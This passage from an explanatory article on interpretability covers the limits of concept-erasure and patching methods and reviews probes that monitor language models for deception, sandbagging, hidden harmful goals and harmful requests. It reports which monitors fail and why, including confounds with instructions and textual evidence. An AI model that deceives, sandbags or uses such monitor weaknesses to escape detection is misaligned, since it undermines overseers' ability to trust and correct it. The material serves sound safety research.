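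The shared features' advantage is partly built in, because the selection favoured features that the answer was sensitive to. On statements kept out of the selection, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for shared features against 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. Most flips were from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the removal pushed answers towards "False" without making the model more honest. The study covers one model at one layer.

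### How an intervention inherits the probe's error

An intervention measures the effect of whatever direction the researcher chooses. If that direction comes from a probe that has mixed the concept with other features, the measured effect will include any effect those features have. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use other features even when the concept's own features separate the two classes perfectly and the others add no accuracy.

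Their lemma concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary between classes to the nearest example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution when the classes are separable. The result depends on the examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's features. If other features could also separate those few examples by the concept label, a maximum-margin probe trained on all the features will give those other features some weight.

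Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with gender and profession. To put numbers on their example, suppose an activation has an entry g for gender, positive for men and negative for women, and an entry p for profession, 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. Most people have a clear gender signal, with g at 3 or −3, and may have either profession. A few have a weak signal, with g at 1 or −1, and in this group the men are surgeons and the women are nurses.

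The sign of g gives everyone's gender correctly, with a margin of 1. The sign of g + p is also always correct, and its margin is 1.41, because profession moves the weak cases further from the boundary. The maximum-margin gender probe therefore weights gender and profession equally. Removing its direction replaces p with (p − g)/2:

| Person | g | p | p after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon, weak signal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
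| Male surgeon | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Male nurse | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Female surgeon | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Female nurse | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Female nurse, weak signal | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A profession classifier that used only the sign of p classified everyone correctly and ignored gender. After the attempt to remove gender, the same classifier depends on it, so it labels the clear-signal male surgeons as nurses and the corresponding female nurses as surgeons.

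The theorem on null-space projection generalises this. The first projection either mixes the concept with the task's features or, if the probe gave the concept no weight, damages only the task's features. Later projections can't repair this, and they keep shrinking the activation as long as each new probe finds a new direction. In the example, gender is still partly readable after the first round, so INLP removes the remaining direction and leaves nothing of the activation.

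A drop in performance under amnesic probing therefore doesn't show that the network used the concept. In this example, both of the method's controls would support the false conclusion that the classifier had used gender. If the activation had hundreds of other entries, removing a random direction would hardly affect p. Giving back the gender label, as 1 for men and −1 for women, would restore perfect accuracy, because the sign of (new p + 1.5 × gender) is right for all six groups.

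Kumar and colleagues also tested real language classifiers that they had trained not to use a concept, by keeping the concept constant in the training data. Removing the concept with INLP should not have harmed these classifiers. But when the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, removing information about whether negation words were present reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, INLP made a classifier sensitive to sentence length, which it had previously ignored. By the time its accuracy started to fall, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

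### When the eraser is exact

LEACE avoids the error in the table. With equal numbers of all six kinds of people, it changes p to p − (5g + 3p)/38, which always has the same sign as p, so the profession classifier still classifies everyone correctly. But even an exact eraser removes whatever is correlated with the label. The lender's network kept only income, which averages 0.8 in North and 0.2 elsewhere. Because the activation holds nothing else, LEACE has to replace every income with 0.5 to equalise those averages. Every applicant then scores 50, and the network appears to rely completely on postcode.

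He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no choice of eraser avoids this conflict when two yes-or-no labels are associated. Suppose an eraser made men and women have the same average activation among surgeons, and also among nurses. The overall difference between men and women would then be

(share of surgeons among men − share among women) × (surgeon average − nurse average)

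Suppose a dataset contains only surgeons and nurses, and an eraser removes the linear signal for gender within each profession. Male and female surgeons then have the same average representation, and so do male and female nurses. The overall averages for men and women can still differ. Their difference equals the gap between the surgeon and nurse averages, multiplied by the gap between the share of men who are surgeons and the share of women who are. Erasing gender overall requires this product to be zero. If the shares differ, surgeons and nurses must have the same average, so no linear classifier could tell them apart. An eraser that removes gender overall must therefore either destroy the linear signal for profession or leave gender readable within at least one profession.

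Erasing the concept within each value of the task label, as the study's variant of LEACE does, is usually a better test of reliance. In the lender's network, income doesn't vary with postcode among high earners or among low earners, so this erasure would change nothing and the test would correctly show no reliance. But the researcher has to know which correlated label to hold fixed.

### Completeness and selectivity

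Researchers can check an edit before drawing conclusions from its effect. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, define two measures for this. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changed other properties. Both come from validation probes, which report a probability for each value of a property:

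completeness = 1 − distance between the target's probabilities after the edit and the intended ones

selectivity = 1 − distance between another property's probabilities before and after the edit

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, rescaled so that both measures run from 0 to 1. The validation probes use separate training data in which the two properties are independent, because otherwise they could have the same error as the probe used to choose the edit.

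The tests used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the nearby noun "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either one is low. These are the results at the final layer:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
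|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP would get a completeness of 0.33 if the validation probe still assigned 83 percent probability to the subject's grammatical number. If BERT's answers changed little after such an edit, that would be weak evidence about whether BERT relies on that concept. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation across their decision boundaries, and it had the largest effect on BERT's choice of verb. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable.

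The comparison may be somewhat unfair to removal. English subjects are always singular or plural, so the validation probes had not been trained on activations without number, which removal is meant to produce. Canby and colleagues think this probably explains the low scores, and they regard it as a problem with the idea of removal itself. They did not test LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, where its own method for switching values had perfect completeness and was usually the most reliable of the four compared.

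### Backup pathways

Even a complete and selective edit at one place can miss reliance if the network has another copy of the information. Suppose A is 1 or −1 and a network stores it in two entries. The network outputs the first entry unless that entry is close to zero, in which case it outputs the second. Removing only the first entry has no effect because the network outputs the second instead, and removing only the second has no effect because the network isn't using it. Removing both reveals that the output depends on A. Patching the first entry from 1 to −1 also reveals this, because the network still outputs that entry.

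Such backups exist in real networks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that McGrath and colleagues found later components of large language models that are normally inactive but switch on when an earlier one is disabled. Sharma and colleagues found an alternative route in a small Transformer that matched verbs to their subjects. In three of four training runs, blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the network also used the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both.

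### Dormant pathways

Patching can also make the opposite mistake and create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three internal units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant (always zero). Only the third transmits the value of x to the output.

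Suppose a target input of 1 gives unit values of (1, 0, 1) and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises each of the first two units by 2, which changes the target's values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. A researcher would conclude that this direction carries the signal, but the patch has used the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

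The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to, the model predicts "Mary", using the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues searched one MLP layer for a direction that would change this behaviour when patched. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average. Patching the entire MLP layer instead increased the preference by 8 percent.

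This comparison with the full layer was one of two checks that exposed the problem. The other deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply by zero. That part can't affect the output, so deleting it shouldn't change the effect of a genuine direction, but the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the main stream of activations that the layers share passed the same test, since its effect fell only from 141 to 128 percent. Anything over 100 means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

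The MLP layer might still represent the order of the names, in two parts whose effects cancel. This is mathematically possible, and in the three-unit network, which direction is real and which is illusory depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues consider this explanation implausible in real models, because they expect illusory directions in every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. Such directions could also explain why researchers can edit a model's factual knowledge by changing weights in layers that don't store the fact.

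### Reading a null result and a positive one

A null result is evidence against reliance only if the edit could have revealed reliance. A validation probe, trained on data where the concept is independent of its usual correlates, should confirm that the edit changed the concept. The researcher should edit at a point before the network uses the information, and should switch the concept to its opposite value simultaneously in all the places likely to encode it, so that the network can't use an intact copy instead. The same procedure should also have an effect when applied to a concept the network is known to use. If any of these conditions isn't met, the researcher can conclude only that this particular edit made no difference.

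A positive result is evidence that the network relies on the concept only if the effect came from changing the concept rather than from something else in the edit. The output should change in the way the concept predicts, and by more than it does for random edits of the same size, while the outputs of validation probes for correlated attributes should not change. For a patch along one direction, the effect should remain after the disconnected part is removed. Kumar and colleagues also recommend applying the procedure to a classifier known not to use the concept. If that classifier's performance drops too, a similar drop in the network under study is no evidence that it relies on the concept.

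## Probes that watch for deception and harmful requests

A probe can be useful without passing any of these intervention tests. Companies that run language models want to catch users who ask for help with crimes, and models that lie or sabotage their work. Using a linear probe to look for both takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum. How much evidence people need about a probe depends on how they use its score.

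### Prediction and attribution

A monitor only has to predict well on the inputs it will receive. Claiming that a model knows it is lying, or intends harm, requires evidence that the monitor's score tracks knowledge or intent rather than something correlated with it.

Suppose researchers build a test set by getting a model to lie. In 95 percent of the lies, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) tells the model to deceive the user, and no honest transcript contains such an instruction. A probe that detects only the instruction catches 95 percent of the lies with no false alarms. It will be a good monitor wherever lies keep coming from such instructions, even though it doesn't measure lying. But it will miss any lie the model tells without the instruction, and it will raise a false alarm if the model receives the instruction and answers honestly.

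Held-out accuracy is rarely enough to validate a safety monitor, because developers can seldom be sure that its inputs won't change. Models seldom deceive spontaneously, so researchers mostly collect examples of deception by instructing or pressuring them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one, but these figures pool instructed and spontaneous deception. The detector distinguished truthful responses almost perfectly from instructed deception but barely from spontaneous deception.

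A pooled AUROC can hide such a failure because it averages over the deceptive examples. If 90 percent of them were instructed, and the detector ranked those correctly and guessed on the rest, the pooled AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

AUROC is also a poor guide to what share of a monitor's flags will be false when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and at its chosen cut-off a monitor flags 95 percent of deceptive responses and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of a million responses, it will flag 95 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be right.

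### Harmful requests and the form of the question

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests on seven language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out requests from the same two collections.

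On other collections, the probes missed most harmful requests. They flagged between 0 and 30.5 percent of those in HarmBench and between 0.4 and 43.4 percent of those in AdvBench. Moving the cut-off score for flagging a request probably wouldn't have helped much. A new cut-off helps when all the scores in a new collection have shifted together and the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. But in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of the ordinary instructions in a third collection, Dolly.

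Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short word sequences. On held-out requests from the training collections, the classifiers were 84 to 100 percent accurate, and most exceeded 95 percent. Wording alone was therefore enough to achieve the probes' original accuracy. To test what the probes responded to, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly.

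The probes also reacted to dangerous-sounding words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of a set of safe questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

The harmless rewrites are good evidence that the form of a request affects the score. The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because GPT-4o's rewriting may make any text look more like an ordinary instruction. Paraphrasing the harmful requests in the same way would show whether the probes respond to harm at all once the form changes.

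Wang and colleagues' experiments don't support their claim that this kind of learning is inherent to probing. Each class came from a single collection, so the labels "harmful" and "from the harmful collection" are aliased, as kinds of reasoning and datasets were in the study of deduction, induction and abduction. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't fix the failure, but neither change removes the aliasing. When asked directly, three of the language models classified at least 96.5 percent of requests correctly, so they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fairer test would train probes on harmful and harmless requests that share the same forms. The experiments also didn't intervene on the activations, so they test what the probes measure and don't establish how the models decide whether to refuse.

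In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words caused an even larger drop, lowering the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. This confirms that the words affect the score. But an AUROC so far below 0.5 means that the edited prompts still differed in a way the probe could detect, and removing the words may have created that difference.

### Evidence left in the transcript

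Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test. A transcript of sandbagging may contain a system prompt that asks for poor answers, or written reasoning in which the model plans to give them. A probe can get a high AUROC by detecting that text, but so could a monitor that only reads the transcript.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much such text contributes to probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out this text lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered transcripts, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

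The silent models matter because discarding only the activations at the revealing words may not remove all the written evidence. Attention may already have copied the information to later positions. An AUROC of 0.51 is almost chance, so the sandbagging probe's success depended heavily on written evidence. Another probe might still find a trace of silent sandbagging in the activations.

A monitor can rely on textual evidence without harm if real transcripts will contain that evidence too. But a text classifier that takes little compute may then do just as well, and the main reason to read activations is to catch what can't be detected from the text.

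### Probes trained on instructed lies

The standard training data for deception probes pair each statement with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't detect whether the statement is true instead.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, trained probes on such pairs and on role-play scenarios in which a character benefits from lying. They tested the probes on a Llama model in more realistic situations, including ones where it concealed insider trading or sandbagged. The AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets of this kind. This is evidence that the probes generalise, because the simple training pairs look very different from these situations. The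 researchers also set a cut-off that flagged at most 1 percent of neutral chats and measured how much deception the probes caught at that cut-off. This is a sensible check for a monitor, but neutral chats contain few honest answers given under pressure to lie.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions as themselves and as characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently said, even if the character would believe it. Such an answer still gives the user a falsehood, though some people wouldn't call role-play lying.

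At first, every true answer followed the default system prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they made truth conflict with obedience. For example, the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared the true but disobedient "(13)" with the false but obedient "[11]". The table shows the AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B.

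| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
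| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the last test, every earlier probe in the table usually ranked false but obedient answers above true but disobedient ones. The instruction pairs may explain why. Von Klinski and colleagues describe their statements as true facts, and a true statement that follows an instruction to be dishonest disobeys it, so "dishonest" and "disobedient" apply to the same examples in the training data.

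Disobedience can't explain every failure under the shared prompt, where the true answers also go against the instructions. Two of the probes that did worst on the obedience test performed almost the same when the prompt was shared. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 with the shared prompt. As von Klinski and colleagues say, other confounders probably remain.

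They trained their new probe on simple true and false statements, negated versions of these, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Those questions appear with both right and wrong answers, labelled by truth, so the true answer disobeys the instruction. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. The shared-prompt result is more informative, because the training data contain no characters with false beliefs. The study tests what the probe's score tracks but doesn't intervene to find out what the model uses.

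### One probe or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction pairs by rewording them. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, the choice of facts 2.5 percent, and the choice of layer 2.7 percent.

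They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the usual instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type of probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The larger gain is partly a result of hindsight, because each winning probe was chosen using the same data that measured its success. The probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent by chance. On artificial datasets with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the usual one in 12 of 16 cases. Matching therefore seems to help, but a developer who has to choose a probe in advance should expect a gain of less than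 0.108.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the instructions matters more than changing the facts. But a probe that detected whether the model was obeying its instructions would produce the same pattern. In one of their examples, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, and the usual probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. A probe that detected disobedience would also have flagged that answer.

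Probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the labels within a dataset. However, there was no text-only baseline, so some of that success could come from wording peculiar to the dataset.

*Rift* (2026) also reports that deception probes transfer. A probe trained on Qwen models detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and in several languages. To make the models comparable, the study represented each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 shared examples. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so the study also padded the honest prompts to the same length. This rules out length as the explanation, but the probe could still be detecting the instruction to lie, and it would transfer just as well if every model represents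 that instruction in a similar way.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also steered the models' activations. It found that being able to detect deception does not always make it possible to control it. Similarly, removing the features most aligned with the earlier truth probe had little effect on the model's answers.

### Falsehood probes on large models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence so far that such monitors can work. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. To avoid measuring belief, they mostly used statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript.

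Many of the transcripts have a crossed design, in which a truthful or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then by either "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so neither the word nor the earlier deception alone predicts the label. The dataset also has balanced labels and controls for transcript length and number of messages.

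The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that carried out ordinary computer tasks. Some of the agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden harmful task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

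The gap was larger at a cut-off strict enough to keep false alarms at 1 percent. One probe on Qwen3.5-397B then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards than a text monitor running Kimi K3, a large model. The text monitors could see the agents' actions but not their written reasoning. The probes' AUROC on SHADE-Arena was higher for two of the three largest models. All the probes did much worse on the smallest model of each family.

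The probes had one advantage over the text monitors, which couldn't see the system prompt. The agents had read the instruction for the hidden task, so a probe might have detected traces of it in their activations. Two features of the experiment limit this explanation. Steps taken before the agent started the hidden task counted as negatives, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on them. At the same cut-off, the probes also beat the model's own tendency to answer "Yes" or "No", which depends on the same context.

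One of the best probes was nonlinear, a small Transformer that read activations from several layers and many tokens. Flexible probes like this suit monitoring, but their accuracy is harder to attribute to the network rather than to the probe itself.

Another experiment removed the textual evidence by having two versions of Qwen3.6-27B deny the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so only its denials were lies. A probe separated them from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. In a broader test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight versions about goals they had and goals they lacked. The AUROC was at least 0.904 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which had learned to sandbag on mathematics.

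The probe had no overall advantage here over asking the model. Its median AUROC was 0.908, while comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.913. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar result from a lie-detection competition. The winning entry among methods with access to a model's internals based its score on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

One version promoted a fictional company to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the model's denials to enterprise customers. On its denials to free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. They give a similar explanation for the mathematics result, which rose to 0.93 once the transcript contained an example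 of the hidden behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, but they need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. Otherwise, any miss could be explained by saying that the model wasn't lying. Whether or not the model was lying, the probe would have missed the goal if an auditor had used a free account.

None of these experiments changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed, so they support using the probes as monitors much more strongly than they support any claim about how the models produce lies.

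### Restricting what a probe can use

Von Klinski and colleagues tried to fix probes by changing the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, keep the data and restrict the directions available to the probe. They trained on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested on insider trading and sandbagging. Their method has four steps:

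1. Find the 100 principal components of the training activations, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.
2. For each component, have a language model describe how the eight examples with the highest values differ from the eight with the lowest.
3. Have a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how well that difference should carry over to other situations.
4. Keep the components that get the top rating in two separate runs, and train the probe on those alone.

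No component scored above 6, so 6 became the top rating, and 19 components qualified. The table compares the resulting probe with alternatives, including some that use labelled examples from the test situation.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
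| Trained on the test situation | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On a third dataset, where the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, the choice made little difference. A probe restricted to the components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the ordinary one, so a large weight showed only that a component was useful for the role-play data.

The method can't separate aliased attributes. If every deceptive training example is also disobedient, both attributes end up in the same component, and dropping that component to remove the confusion also removes the signal for deception. Yoo and Skapars also acknowledge that they studied one model and one training set, and didn't remove the chosen components from the model to test what those components do.

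### What laboratories say about activation monitors

Anthropic has become more interested in monitors that inspect a model's activations because its other methods may be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 3 statement, Lindsey (2026) says the company worries about monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.

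Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says that investigations of past incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Determining that requires attribution, which a score that only predicts misbehaviour can't provide.

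Researchers who build probes disagree about how quickly developers should adopt them. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI strongly recommend activation probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, but warn that false alarms could be a problem in practice. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about, test probes on matching scenarios, and combine them with other safeguards.
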